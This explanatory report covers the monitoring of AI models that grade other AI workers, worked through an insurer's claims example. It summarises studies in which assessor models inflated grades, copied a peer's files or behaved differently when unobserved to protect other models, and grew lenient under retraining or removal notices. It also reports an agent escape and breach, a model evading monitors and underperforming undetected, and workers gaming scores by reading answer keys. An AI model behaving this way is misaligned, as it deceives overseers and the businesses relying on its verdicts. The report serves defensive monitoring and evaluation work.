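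More training can also change the form of the behaviour. The second group tested three successive training stages of OLMo-3-7B, whose developer publishes intermediate versions. The combined rate of protective behaviour was 16.3, 17.5 and 15.1 at the three stages. From the first stage to the last, the rate of copying the peer's files fell from 9.1 to 2.8, while the rate of behaving differently when unobserved rose from 0.7 to 5.0. A business that tested this model only for file copying would have seen an improvement, even though the total barely changed. The result comes from one small model and may not apply to large commercial ones.

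### One short notice and 18,240 judgments

The peer-preservation scenarios change several things together: the assessor has a history with the peer, access to files and a threshold to clear. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta and colleagues changed only a short notice in the assessor's instructions. They collected 1,520 responses before any judging began and never altered them. The collection had equal numbers of four types:

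- Correct responses, which were helpful and clearly safe.
- Borderline responses, which were subtly harmful, misleading or flawed.
- Refusals to answer the question.
- Overtly harmful responses from existing datasets.

Of the 1,520 responses, 1,200 were to questions from two safety test sets, HarmBench and WildGuard, and the other 320 were to general questions from MT-Bench.

Three assessors labelled each response safe or unsafe under four framings. The baseline instruction was to be a helpful assistant. The other three framings added a notice headed "important context". One notice stated that models with consistently low scores would be retrained, the second that these models would be permanently removed from service, and the third that models with high scores would be deployed to millions of users. The experiment covered 1,520 responses and produced 18,240 judgments.

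The measure is the verdict shift:

ΔV = (100 / N) × Σ (vᵢ with notice − vᵢ without notice)

Here N is the number of responses, and vᵢ is 1 if the assessor labels response i unsafe and 0 if safe. The result is the percentage-point change in the share of responses labelled unsafe. A negative number means the assessor became more lenient. If a notice makes an assessor change ten of 150 verdicts from unsafe to safe and four from safe to unsafe, the shift is −6/150, or −4 points.

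The shifts were largest for the borderline responses. The table shows the percentage of borderline responses in the two safety test sets that each assessor labelled unsafe. DeepSeek-R1-32B is a smaller model trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

| Assessor and test set | No notice | Retraining | Removal | Wide deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, HarmBench | 38.7 | 32.7 | 33.3 | 34.7 |
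| DeepSeek-R1-32B, HarmBench | 33.1 | 26.0 | 30.8 | 23.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3, HarmBench | 38.7 | 32.7 | 33.3 | 31.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, WildGuard | 41.3 | 41.3 | 43.3 | 43.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, WildGuard | 34.9 | 33.3 | 28.4 | 37.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3, WildGuard | 43.3 | 40.7 | 40.0 | 39.3 |

Gupta and colleagues highlight the peak effect, a fall from 33.1% to 23.3%, which is about 15 of 150 responses, or a relative fall of 30%. It occurred when the notice promised wide deployment, although they attribute it to the threat of removal in one passage of their discussion. Even without a notice, all three assessors missed more than half of the borderline responses.

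Gupta and colleagues also report a mean relative fall of about 17% for borderline responses, but that average includes only the groups in which the assessor became more lenient. Averaging the figures in their detailed tables for both safety test sets gives about 14% for those groups and about 10% for all groups, including those in which the assessor stayed the same or became stricter.

### How strong is the evidence of leniency?

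To show that the shift is systematic, Gupta and colleagues count its direction in 72 comparisons with the baseline, one for each combination of three assessors, four types of response, three notices and two safety test sets. They report that the shift was zero or negative in 58 of these, and that a result this lopsided would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 times if leniency and strictness were equally likely.

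The count includes comparisons in which nothing changed. The detailed tables show 46 negative shifts, 10 zeros and 16 positive shifts, so 56 are at or below zero, not 58. Six of the ten zeros come from Qwen2.5-72B's judgments of refusals. It had already labelled none of them unsafe, so it could not have become more lenient. Without the ten zeros, 46 of 62 shifts were negative, still a clear majority.

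The calculation also treats the 72 comparisons as independent, but they share data. The experiment compares all three notices with the same baseline run, so if an assessor happened to be unusually strict in that run, all three notices would appear to make it more lenient. This risk is greatest for DeepSeek-R1-32B, which ran at a temperature of 0.6, so some of its verdicts would have changed between runs even without a change of notice. The same responses also appear under every notice and every assessor. The evidence is therefore weaker than the reported probability suggests, but measuring how much weaker would require repeated baseline runs.

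The results also differ between the two safety test sets. On HarmBench, 30 shifts were negative and 3 positive, and the average shift was −2.7 points. On WildGuard, 16 were negative and 13 positive, and the average was −0.5. Gupta and colleagues report averages of between about −2 and −3.5 points for each combination of assessor and notice across both sets, but the nine averages calculated from their detailed tables are smaller, from −0.3 to −2.6, though all are still negative. A business should expect a modest average effect that depends heavily on the material.

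The MT-Bench results, which are not part of the 72 comparisons, are closer to ordinary business work because many of the borderline answers are simply flawed. DeepSeek-V3 labelled 73.8% of those answers unsafe without a notice and 61.3% when the notice promised deployment. That 12.5-point fall is larger than the highlighted peak. But it became stricter with refusals, labelling 66.3% unsafe under the removal notice, up from 55.0% without one. An assessor that simply favoured the model under threat would have become more lenient with both. "Unsafe" is also an odd label for a poor answer to a harmless question, so it is hard to know what standard the assessors were applying.

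Gupta and colleagues expected the promise of deployment to make assessors stricter, because a mistake would reach millions of people, but all three assessors became more lenient on average. The researchers suggest that any mention of high stakes may trigger a habit of avoiding conflict, which the models acquired in training. A simpler possibility is that the assessors were trying to help the assessed model, since a lenient verdict benefits it under all three notices, by avoiding retraining or removal or by earning deployment. However, the threat of permanent removal, the most serious consequence, did not produce the most leniency overall.

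The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of consequences from the effect of having a notice, because the baseline had no "important context" at all. A fairer comparison would include an equally emphatic notice about something irrelevant, such as the date of the audit. Other research shows that instructions can sway assessors for reasons unrelated to stakes. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small models as assessors, found that Llama-3.1-8B's performance fell by 10.2% when it was instructed to give partial credit and overlook minor errors, because it began to accept wrong solutions with plausible reasoning. The best assessors in that study barely changed under any of six such instructions.

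In *Grounded but Not Immune*, false claims about the work changed verdicts most when they appeared in the assessor's standing instructions or in a final message, and had about half that effect in the middle of the record. Gupta and colleagues put their notices in the standing instructions, one of the more influential positions. However, on four of the five test sets in *Grounded but Not Immune*, a false claim of failure overturned more correct verdicts than a matching false claim of success. So general suggestibility alone does not explain why the stakes notices made assessors more lenient.

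All three assessors in the stakes experiment are open-weight models from 2024 and early 2025. Gupta and colleagues did not test the leading commercial models, which may respond to the stakes more, less or not at all.

### How a lenient shift would look in the insurer's figures

A more lenient assessor misses more bad cases but also raises fewer false alarms. With the retraining notice on HarmBench, Qwen2.5-72B labelled 32.7% of the borderline responses unsafe, down from 38.7%, and 7.3% of the correct responses unsafe, down from 10.0%. The second drop is only four of 150 responses, so it illustrates the effect but is not a reliable estimate.

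Suppose the same proportional changes affected the illustrative insurer's assessor after an engineer added a sentence about retraining to its prompt:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Bad cases flagged | 300 | 253 |
| Missed cases | 200 | 247 |
| False alarms | 95 | 69 |
| Total flags | 395 | 322 |
| Share of flags that are right | 76% | 79% |

The claims handlers would have fewer files to open, and a larger share of those files would contain a real mistake. Judging by their monthly report, the assessor would seem to have improved, while 47 more bad decisions went through unseen. The drop in total flags is a warning sign, but flags would also drop if the worker made fewer mistakes. To find out whether the assessor had become more lenient or the worker had improved, the insurer would have to give the assessor the same claims with and without the added sentence.

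### What did the models write about their reasons?

DeepSeek-R1-32B writes out its reasoning before it gives an answer. Gupta and colleagues searched that reasoning for signs that the model had taken the notice into account, using a list of phrases about retraining, removal, deployment, stakes in general, and strategic caution. They found no match in any of the 4,560 judgments made under the three notices, and concluded that the assessor acted on the notice without acknowledging it.

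A keyword search can't establish that much. It misses wording that isn't on the list, and it can't distinguish an influence the model didn't mention from no influence at all. Most verdicts stayed the same under the notices, so most of the 4,560 pieces of reasoning had no shift to explain. The zero is also surprising, because the list included ordinary expressions such as "consequence", "production" and "I need to be careful", which could easily come up when a model discusses dangerous chemicals or drugs. Before relying on the result, someone should confirm that the search finds these phrases in reasoning known to contain them.

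The replication of the peer-preservation study found the opposite pattern. Its researchers used GPT-4.1-mini to classify whether the written reasoning of two Kimi models acknowledged a conflict between the instructions and the model's action, and whether it gave a justification. The reasoning did both in 99% of the Kimi K2.5 transcripts with protective behaviour and in most Kimi K3 transcripts. The researchers checked the classification of 35 Kimi K3 transcripts themselves. The published examples of Kimi K3's reasoning come from scenarios about copying files, where the conflict is hard to overlook because the model has to take a forbidden action.

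There is some similar evidence from grading. In the original study, the researchers asked models to reason on a scratch pad and told them nobody would monitor it. According to Kahn, Gemini 3 Flash weighed accurate scores against protecting its partner, and Gemini 3 Pro wrote elaborate technical justifications for marking wrong answers as correct.

These findings can all be true, because the experiments differ in the model, the task and the method of reading the reasoning. A model working through a long assignment about a named peer has many more chances to mention what will happen to that peer than a model labeling a single paragraph. A business that monitors its assessor by reading its reasoning can learn from an admission that consequences influenced the verdict, but the absence of one is weak evidence that the verdict was sound.

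### Are the scenarios realistic?

Critics can object that the peer-preservation scenarios are artificial. They take place in an invented company, the data guarantee failure, and the documents emphasize both the shutdown and the relationship. Few businesses give an assessor a trust score for the model it is grading. The original researchers partly addressed this objection by running the file-copying scenarios in Gemini CLI and OpenCode, two tools that companies use to build agents. Kahn reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro still frequently copied the peer's files. The software in this test was more realistic, but the story in the documents was still invented, and the test did not cover grading.

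A related objection is that the wording of a prompt can cause misbehaviour. Kahn describes Google DeepMind research into earlier experiments in which models blackmailed people or schemed to avoid their own shutdown. DeepMind found that the behaviour came largely from prompts that stressed the importance of achieving the assigned goal. Without that language, the risk fell to almost nothing, and businesses almost never use it in real prompts. Song, the Berkeley computer scientist who led the peer-preservation research, told Kahn that her team's prompts contained no such language. If so, it cannot explain her results, although other features of the scenarios might.

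A later Google DeepMind study is some evidence that such behaviour is uncommon in ordinary use. In *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity*, Krakovna, Lindner and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini models opportunities to scheme during coding tasks in Google's own research software, and saw no scheming unless the prompts encouraged independent action or supplied a hidden goal. They did not test whether a model would inflate another model's grade, so their result does not contradict Song's.

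The stakes experiment is harder to criticize as elaborately staged, because its single notice could easily appear in a real prompt. An engineer might well write that "workers with low scores will be replaced" to make the assessor more careful. The experiment's weaknesses are that the effect was modest and the assessors were older models.

### The verdict and the motive

Researchers disagree about why this happens. Song, a member of the original team, told Kahn, "We actually do not really know." The possible explanations listed in her team's paper are role-playing, patterns copied from training data, an overgeneralised idea of harm, and a genuine drive to preserve other models. Fortune (2026) quotes the researchers as suggesting "a general aversion to causing perceived harm to other agents".

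The models may be role-playing, since a story about loyal colleagues and a looming shutdown resembles much fiction. If so, the behaviour might disappear in a routine claims queue with no characters. The finding about human employees counts against an explanation based purely on loyalty between AI models. It fits a broad aversion to harm, but it also fits role-play, because stories about protecting a colleague from dismissal are just as common.

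Newer research has not settled the matter. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) studied five more recent models and found behaviour that often looked like concern for other models' welfare. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed more of it towards their own model families. Cassel and colleagues call this concern "apparent" because they could not easily determine whether it caused the behaviour.

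A wrong payment of AUD 250 costs the insurer the same whether the assessor was imitating a story, avoiding conflict or reacting to an emphatic sentence. The insurer can measure the shift in verdicts on its own claims without knowing which of these explains it, and it can remove unnecessary information about consequences from the prompt. Song similarly considers the practical implications of her results the same whatever the mechanism.

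The cause of the leniency does matter for predicting where else it will appear. If a particular sentence causes it, deleting that sentence should be enough. But if the assessor responds to any sign that someone will be harmed, a claim file could also trigger the leniency, for example through a customer's letter about losing a home. The assessor might then pass wrongful payments to sympathetic customers, even with no mention of the worker's future. None of these experiments tested this, so an insurer that has deleted the sentence still cannot assume its verdicts are unaffected.

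## How do businesses monitor these workflows, and what should they record?

Most businesses that use AI agents rely on people to check the output, often alongside a model assessor. To find out whether the assessor has changed, a business also needs a record of the assessor's inputs and actions on each case, and a way to detect when its verdicts start to shift.

### Current practice

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports a July to October 2025 survey of people who build AI agents. Thirty-one respondents whose agents were in use or in a pilot answered a question about evaluation. Of these, 74% had people check the outputs, 52% used a model assessor, and 39% did both. With so few answers, the figure for model assessors could easily be 18 percentage points too high or too low. If all three percentages are of the same 31 people, about four used a model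 assessor without any human check.

Most of the agents also took few steps before a person intervened. Of 60 respondents, 68% reported fewer than ten and 47% fewer than five. The illustrative insurer is more automated, since software carries out 96% of its worker's decisions without anyone seeing them.

The researchers also interviewed 20 teams. Every team that used a model assessor combined it with human review. The assessor scored its confidence in each output, experts reviewed the low-confidence cases, and the team also checked a random share of the high-confidence ones. This random check matters because a biased assessor can be wrong with high confidence, and experts who reviewed only low-confidence cases would never see those errors. One team that used this approach prepares requests for insurance approval by looking up coverage, reviewing medical necessity and identifying risks, always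 in that order.

Pan and colleagues recruited many respondents through events at Berkeley and their own professional networks, and the field has changed since 2025. They present their findings as evidence of how teams work, not as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

### Monitoring at OpenAI

OpenAI has described how it monitors its own agents. In March 2026, GPT-5.4 Thinking, then its most capable model, reviewed 99.9% of the company's internal coding-agent traffic. The monitor received everything the agent had seen and done, including its tool calls and written reasoning. People reviewed the more severe cases within 30 minutes. OpenAI also had other models, including older ones, review the same runs, which offers some protection if a model overlooks misbehaviour by a copy of itself.

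OpenAI said that the monitor had flagged everything employees had independently reported, along with other cases. This is a weak test of the catch rate because it leaves out any misbehaviour that both the employees and the monitor missed.

By mid-July 2026, OpenAI had changed its monitoring system because a model trained for long tasks had misbehaved during internal use in ways that earlier tests had not covered. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that controls on single actions were no longer enough, because a series of acceptable steps could lead to an unacceptable outcome. The new monitor reviews the whole run as it develops. It can pause the run and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. A claims workflow can have the same problem. An assessor that reads one claim at a time may find each of twenty payments reasonable without seeing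 that they all go to one bank account.

The 99.9% figure covered only coding traffic. In July 2026, agents in an internal cybersecurity evaluation escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had not switched on its misalignment monitors for those evaluations, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language news report. A high coverage figure can therefore leave out a whole category of work. An insurer that monitors "all claims decisions" should check whether that includes retries, test runs and manual corrections by staff.

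By late October, OpenAI had extended the monitoring to all training runs and evaluations of its most capable models. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) sets out four automated layers followed by a human response:

- Activation probes, which are small classifiers, look for worrying patterns in a model's internal activity. OpenAI tunes them to catch as much as possible, even at the cost of false alarms.
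- A reviewing model reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use.
- An investigating agent reconstructs what happened and can read the agent's full history.
- For sensitive work, an automated investigation compares the transcript with network logs and other records before deciding whether to alert a person.

NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that OpenAI also sends for review a random 5% of the activity that passes the first layer, to find what the probes missed. Internal coding traffic skips the probes and goes straight to the reviewing model.

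OpenAI replayed the recorded Hugging Face incident with the new monitors running. They alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before the point of the original breach, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI ran this reconstruction itself, and Diario TI notes that no independent validation has been published. In a real case in September, a model in training reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

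A business that rents its models cannot normally build activation probes, because it has no access to the model's internal activity. It can copy the rest of the design by running a cheap check on every decision, then reviewing more closely the decisions that the check flags and a random sample of those it passes. For the illustrative insurer, a 5% sample of passed decisions would be about 480 a month.

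A business also cannot rely on its model provider to do this monitoring. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the company now monitors all external use of GPT-6 Astra that involves tools. An assessor that only reads a claim file and returns a verdict uses no tools, so this monitoring would not cover it. Even where the monitoring applies, it looks for problems such as deception and unauthorised actions. The provider has no way of knowing an insurer's own rules, such as a policy exclusion for food worth less than AUD 50.

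### Why results are hard to act on

A business can collect plenty of results and still not know what to fix. Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, interviewed 19 people who build products on language models in sectors such as healthcare, law and education. The participants often could not tell whether a failure came from the prompt, the model, or the step that finds documents for the model to read.

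Seventeen of the 19 participants collected feedback from users, often with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. One who worked on legal research found this feedback of little use because an answer can go wrong in several ways and the button doesn't show which. Some teams added a menu of likely reasons for dissatisfaction. Another participant linked every test to a written requirement, so a failed test showed which requirement the product had broken.

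Only three of the 19 used model assessors, and another rejected the method as an untraceable "black box". The interviews took place in early 2025, so model assessors may be more common among such teams now.

The insurer's monthly report has the same weakness as the thumbs-down button, because a manager who reads "395 flags, 300 of them correct" can't tell whether to change the prompt, the documents or the model. To narrow that down, someone has to review individual cases, and each record has to contain enough to explain the verdict.

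### What to record for each case

In the earlier example of a lapsed policy, the log contained only the claim, the approval and the word "pass", so it was consistent with four explanations. A more useful trace of the same claim would have eight fields.

| Field | What to store | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Case | Case number, time and attempt number | Claim for AUD 250 of spoiled food, first attempt |
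| Evidence seen | Everything the assessor received or looked up | Claim form, storm report, worker's explanation; no policy record |
| Instructions | The full prompt, including anything software added | Scoring guide, plus a sentence about replacing workers with low scores |
| Model version | The model requested, the model that replied, and the settings | Same version as last month, temperature zero |
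| Verdict | The assessor's exact answer and how software interpreted it | "Pass", interpreted as a pass |
| Reasons | Any explanation or written reasoning | "The worker confirmed that the policy is active" |
| Action taken | What software or a person did next | Payment released without human review |
| Later outcome | What the business learned afterwards, when and how | Internal audit found the lapsed policy 40 days later |

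Judging from this trace, the likely cause is that the assessor never received the policy record and based its stated reason on the worker's word. An engineer could test this by running the assessor twice more, once with the policy record added to the evidence and once with only the sentence about replacement removed, to see whether either change alters the verdict. One claim is too few to confirm the cause, but the engineer could search the traces for every other claim that the assessor passed without seeing a policy record.

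The evidence field should hold copies of documents, not links to them. A link to the policy database would show the policy's current status, which may differ from its status when the assessor read it. If the assessor can run its own searches, the trace should include the results. Without them, nobody can rerun the assessor on the same evidence.

Businesses need to track model versions with particular care because a new version can break a workflow that worked with the old one. Pan and colleagues found teams that kept older models running for this reason. A provider may also change a model without changing its name, as researchers suspect happened with Gemini 3 Flash. The version field won't show such a change, but recording the time of each verdict can help to date it.

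The attempt number matters when software sends rejected work back for another try. Suppose a worker resubmits a wrong decision unchanged, and the assessor's errors are purely random. The assessor has a 40% chance of passing the decision on the first attempt, but a 78% chance of passing it at least once in three attempts (1 − 0.6³). If the decision passes on a later attempt, a log that keeps only the final verdict will omit the earlier flags.

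Software should record a missing or unreadable verdict as missing, not as a pass. The outcome field should include how each error was discovered, because complaints over-represent wrongful refusals.

### Shared formats, privacy and the law

A workflow may combine models and software from several companies, each with its own records. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) calls for a shared trace format that includes the model called, the tools used and the data accessed. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, provides part of such a format. It includes naming conventions for calls to AI models, with separate fields for the model requested and the model that replied. It has no standard field for what later happened to an insurance claim, so a business has to use its own case number to link the record of a model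 call to the claim's outcome.

Srikumar and Nguyen also warn that logging every model call, reasoning step and tool call would be too expensive to be practical for a bank. They recommend keeping detailed records for high-stakes work and fewer for tasks such as summarising meetings. Detailed records are manageable for the insurer's assessor because it produces only one verdict per claim. If each trace contained 50 kilobytes of text, a month of 10,000 claims would take up about 500 megabytes, plus any photographs.

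Privacy is a harder constraint. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 69% of the deployed systems retrieved confidential or sensitive data. A full trace copies that data to a second place, where engineers with no other reason to read a customer's file may be able to see it. Srikumar and Nguyen recommend deciding from the start what to log, who can read it and how long to keep it. For example, a business could store the documents separately, under tighter access, and delete them sooner than the verdict, model version and outcome. Once the documents are deleted, the business can still chart its flag rate, but it cannot rerun the assessor on those claims.

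The European Union's AI Act sets minimum monitoring and record-keeping requirements for high-risk systems. Article 26 of the text adopted in 2024 applies to "deployers", meaning organisations that use an AI system in their work. They must assign competent people to oversee a high-risk system, and must monitor it according to the provider's instructions. They must also keep the automatically generated logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend its use. Financial institutions can meet the monitoring duty through the governance rules that already apply to them.

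These duties do not apply yet. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026). The list includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance but doesn't mention claims for spoiled food, so the example insurer's workflow would probably fall outside it. Six months may also be too short for the insurer's own purposes if some errors take longer to discover.

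### Warning signals in the records

Once the traces exist, ordinary software can calculate statistics from them every week. The simplest is the share of cases flagged. A sudden rise or fall is a reason to investigate, especially after a change of model or prompt.

If the assessor gives scores rather than only "pass" or "flag", businesses can also monitor how many fall just below and just above the pass mark. Suppose the pass mark is 70 out of 100, and in a normal month 140 decisions score between 65 and 69 and 150 score between 70 and 74. A month with 70 in the lower band and 220 in the upper one would suggest that the assessor was raising borderline scores enough to pass. Scores can also cluster just above the pass mark because the assessor favours round numbers or a worker has learned to do just enough to pass. Businesses should therefore compare the scores with the same assessor's earlier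 ones, not with a smooth curve.

Disagreement between checks can also reveal a problem. If two assessors usually disagree on 2% of claims and the figure rises to 4%, either the claims or at least one of the assessors has changed. Low disagreement doesn't prove that the assessments are right, because two models can make the same mistake. Sometimes a single trace contains the disagreement. The food-ordering agent's gate passed conversations even when its assessor had noted a fault, and counting these cases would have exposed the problem.

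Later reversals, such as successful complaints and recovered payments, are the closest of these signals to the truth, but they arrive late. Pan and colleagues report that insurance agents got feedback only through delayed consequences, such as financial losses or delays in patients' approvals. The insurer should count each reversal against the month of the original decision. To compare months fairly, it should count only reversals made within a fixed period after the decision, such as 60 days. Otherwise, recent months will look better than they should because their mistakes have had less time to surface.

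### A control chart for the claims example

Some variation in the flag rate is chance. A control chart, a tool from factory quality control, shows how much to expect. It plots the rate for each period between two limits, usually three standard deviations above and below the normal rate. The standard deviation, written as sigma, measures the typical size of chance variation. For a share p of n cases, the limits are

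p ± 3 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

In the insurer example, the assessor normally flags 395 of 10,000 claims, so its flag rate, p, is 3.95%. Suppose its catch rate falls from 60% to 42%. It then flags 210 of the 500 bad decisions instead of 300, plus the same 95 good ones. The total drops to 305 flags, and p falls to 3.05%.

| | Week of 2,500 claims | Month of 10,000 claims |
|---|---|---|
| Lower limit | 2.78% | 3.37% |
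| Upper limit | 5.12% | 4.53% |
| Expected flag rate after the change | 3.05% | 3.05% |
| Chance of falling below the lower limit | about 22% | about 97% |

The new rate is inside the weekly limits but outside the monthly ones, so a weekly chart would probably show nothing unusual in the first week. A monthly chart would almost certainly raise an alarm, but only at the end of the month. By then the assessor would have missed 290 bad decisions instead of 200.

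Quality engineers often also investigate when two of three consecutive points fall more than two standard deviations below the normal rate, which can shorten the wait. On the weekly chart, that means points below 3.17%. After the drop in the catch rate, this rule has about a 70% chance of raising an alarm within three weeks. However, each added rule also causes some false alarms.

The formula assumes that every claim is equally likely to be flagged, independently of the others. But a storm can bring in hundreds of similar claims in a few days, and if the assessor flags those more or less often than others, the flag rate will change even though the assessor hasn't. Separate charts for each type of claim reduce this problem, but each chart then has fewer cases, so its limits are wider. The insurer could also base its limits on how much its flag rate varied from week to week in the past.

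Even a genuine alarm doesn't show what caused it. If the assessor stayed the same and the worker's mistakes fell from 500 to about 347, the flag rate would drop by the same amount.

| | Assessor catches less | Worker makes fewer mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Bad decisions | 500 | 347 |
| Correct flags | 210 | 208 |
| False alarms | 95 | 97 |
| Total flags | 305 | 305 |
| Share of flags that are right | 69% | 68% |
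| Missed cases | 290 | 139 |

The claims handlers could not tell these situations apart, because in both they would open the same number of files and find almost the same share of real mistakes. Yet the first situation would have about twice as many missed cases as the second.

A steady flag rate can be misleading too. If the catch rate fell to 42% while the worker's mistakes rose to 720, the assessor would still flag about 395 decisions. The chart would show no change, even though missed cases would have more than doubled, to about 418.

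*How we measure alignment* describes a similar difficulty in OpenAI's own monitoring, where changes in users and tasks complicate comparisons between models, and monitors may miss misbehaviour. One of OpenAI's remedies is to test different models on a fixed set of past conversations. The insurer can similarly run the current assessor on all 10,000 claims and decisions in its traces from an earlier month. If the assessor again flags about 395, it probably hasn't changed much, and if it flags about 305, it probably has. Rerunning only the 395 decisions flagged before would be misleading, because an assessor with partly random errors would flag fewer of them the second time even if nothing had changed.

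For agents that use tools, OpenAI has another model simulate the tools' responses, and inconsistencies in those responses can reveal to the agent that the setting is artificial. The insurer avoids this problem if its assessor reads a stored file and runs no searches.

### What written reasoning can show

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In the experiments described earlier, some assessors wrote openly about protecting another model. But a keyword search of another assessor's reasoning found no mention of the consequences that seemed to have shifted its verdicts.

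A model's reasoning is most useful when it contains something a person can check. A reviewer who reads "The worker confirmed that the policy is active" can tell which document was missing. If the model writes that a low score would be unfair to the worker, the insurer has a good reason to investigate. But the stated reason may not have produced the verdict, so the insurer still has to test a suspected influence by changing it across many cases. Some commercial providers also return only a summary of the reasoning, which may leave out the relevant sentence.

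Chains of thought may also be becoming less useful for monitoring. A 2025 paper co-written by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called them a valuable but "fragile" way of monitoring agents, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*. In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and reported "a substantial decrease" in how well monitors could use its reasoning, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. The decrease is in how much incriminating information the reasoning contains about the model's own misbehaviour, according to the system card (OpenAI's technical report on the model) quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*. OpenAI tested this under ordinary conditions and while encouraging the model to evade the monitor.

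OpenAI says Astra has more control over its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. When testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. The company stresses that its evidence of evasion comes largely from tests that told the model to evade, and that Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often overall than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

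That last figure is ambiguous in the same way as the insurer's flag rate. Astra may have misbehaved less, or the monitor may have caught less because Astra's reasoning revealed less. Astra also did better on OpenAI's other alignment tests, which makes real improvement more plausible.

Future models could be even harder to monitor this way. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes experts' concern about Astra's reported use of looped Transformers, a design in which the model repeats some of its internal processing without writing out the intermediate steps. They worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until people could no longer read a model's reasoning at all.

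This affects how the insurer interprets a change of model. Suppose sympathy for the customer appeared in the old assessor's reasoning for 40 passed claims a month, and appears in the new one's for five. The new assessor may be less influenced by sympathy, or it may write about it less. To check, the insurer could remove the customers' personal stories from a set of stored claims and count how many of each model's verdicts change.

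## Which assessments can be checked against evidence instead of another opinion?

Ordinary software can check whether a policy had lapsed on the day of a storm by comparing the dates on record. A confident explanation from the worker or a notice about retraining can't change the result. Deciding whether a photograph shows spoiled food, however, requires judgement. Most claim files contain both kinds of statement, so a business has to sort the individual statements before deciding which ones need a model's opinion.

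### Sorting one claim file

In the earlier example, the worker approved AUD 250 for spoiled food on a policy that had lapsed a week before. The approval depends on at least six statements, and each needs a different check.

| What can verify it | Statement | Check |
|---|---|---|
| An exact rule | The claim is above the AUD 50 minimum | Compare 250 with 50 |
| Recalculation | The receipts add up to AUD 250 | Add them up again |
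| Reconciliation with a source system | The policy was active on the day of the storm | Read its dates in the policy database |
| An executable test | The payment instruction sends AUD 250 to the customer once | Run it in a test copy of the payment system |
| A later outcome | No other insurer has paid for the same food | Watch for recoveries and audit findings over the next few months |
| Judgement only | The photographs show food that spoiled in the power cut | Ask a claims handler or a model |

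Only the statement about the policy is false. A model that gives one verdict on the whole file may approve it because the other five statements are true. Software that checks each statement separately will stop the payment.

Splitting a broad statement into separate claims often reduces the part that needs judgement. For example, "The storm spoiled the food" contains three claims. Weather records show whether a storm passed over the address, and the electricity company's log shows how long the power was off. A person or model then has to assess only the condition of the food.

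Suppose that 80 of the 200 bad decisions missed by the example assessor contradict the policy database or contain a wrong sum. Running those two checks on all 10,000 claims would raise the number of bad decisions caught from 300 to 380 (from 60% to 76%) and leave 120 undetected. The gain also depends on the source system getting its data independently of the worker. If the claims system copies "policy active" from the worker's report, the two will match even when the report is wrong.

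A business also has to decide what to do when a record and a model disagree. *Veritas* (2026), in which a model writes checks for other agents' work, gives priority to the record. If a comparison of the system's state before and after the task shows that the task failed, nothing the agent said in conversation can overturn that result. The model must also skip any requirement that the available evidence cannot settle, rather than invent a test for it.

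### A field report on misleading scores

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) gives the fullest account of why this priority matters, based on one engineer's several months of running automated loops in production. In each loop, one model rewrote another model's instructions, software ran the new version on a set of test cases, and the loop kept whichever version scored best. A model assessor gave many of the scores. An insurer that rewrites its worker's prompt every week to reduce the number of flags does much the same thing by hand.

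Nine of the ten sets of test cases, or suites, covered contract review and compliance, with between 9 and 100 cases each. In the tenth, an assessor had to rate 54 software directories from 1 to 5 on qualities such as robustness. Wahi counts eleven types of failure in four classes, although the detailed list has twelve entries.

| Class | Failure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Assessor bias | Leniency | The assessor gave 4 for robustness to a program that would run out of memory, and an expert gave it 1 |
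| | Wrong order of severity | It failed a worker that had flagged a forbidden 36-month contract term but not a stray semicolon |
| | Insistence on wording | It rejected a correct explanation that lacked an expected phrase |
| | Score before reasons | It chose a score first and then wrote a justification |
| Scoring software | Default scores | Unreadable replies received a rating of 3 |
| | Format errors | The software crashed on correct answers that arrived as a list |
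| | Rigid matching | It failed correct quotations that left out standard wording |
| Answer key | Reversed labels | Contracts with violations carried the label "compliant" |
| | Malformed case | The key demanded that the worker flag a full stop as a fatal violation |
| Gaming the score | Reading the answers | Workers opened files that contained the answer key |
| | Copying preferred phrases | The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the worker identified defects no more precisely |
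| | Tuning to a small sample | Agreement was 80% on 15 directories and 51.9% on all 54 |

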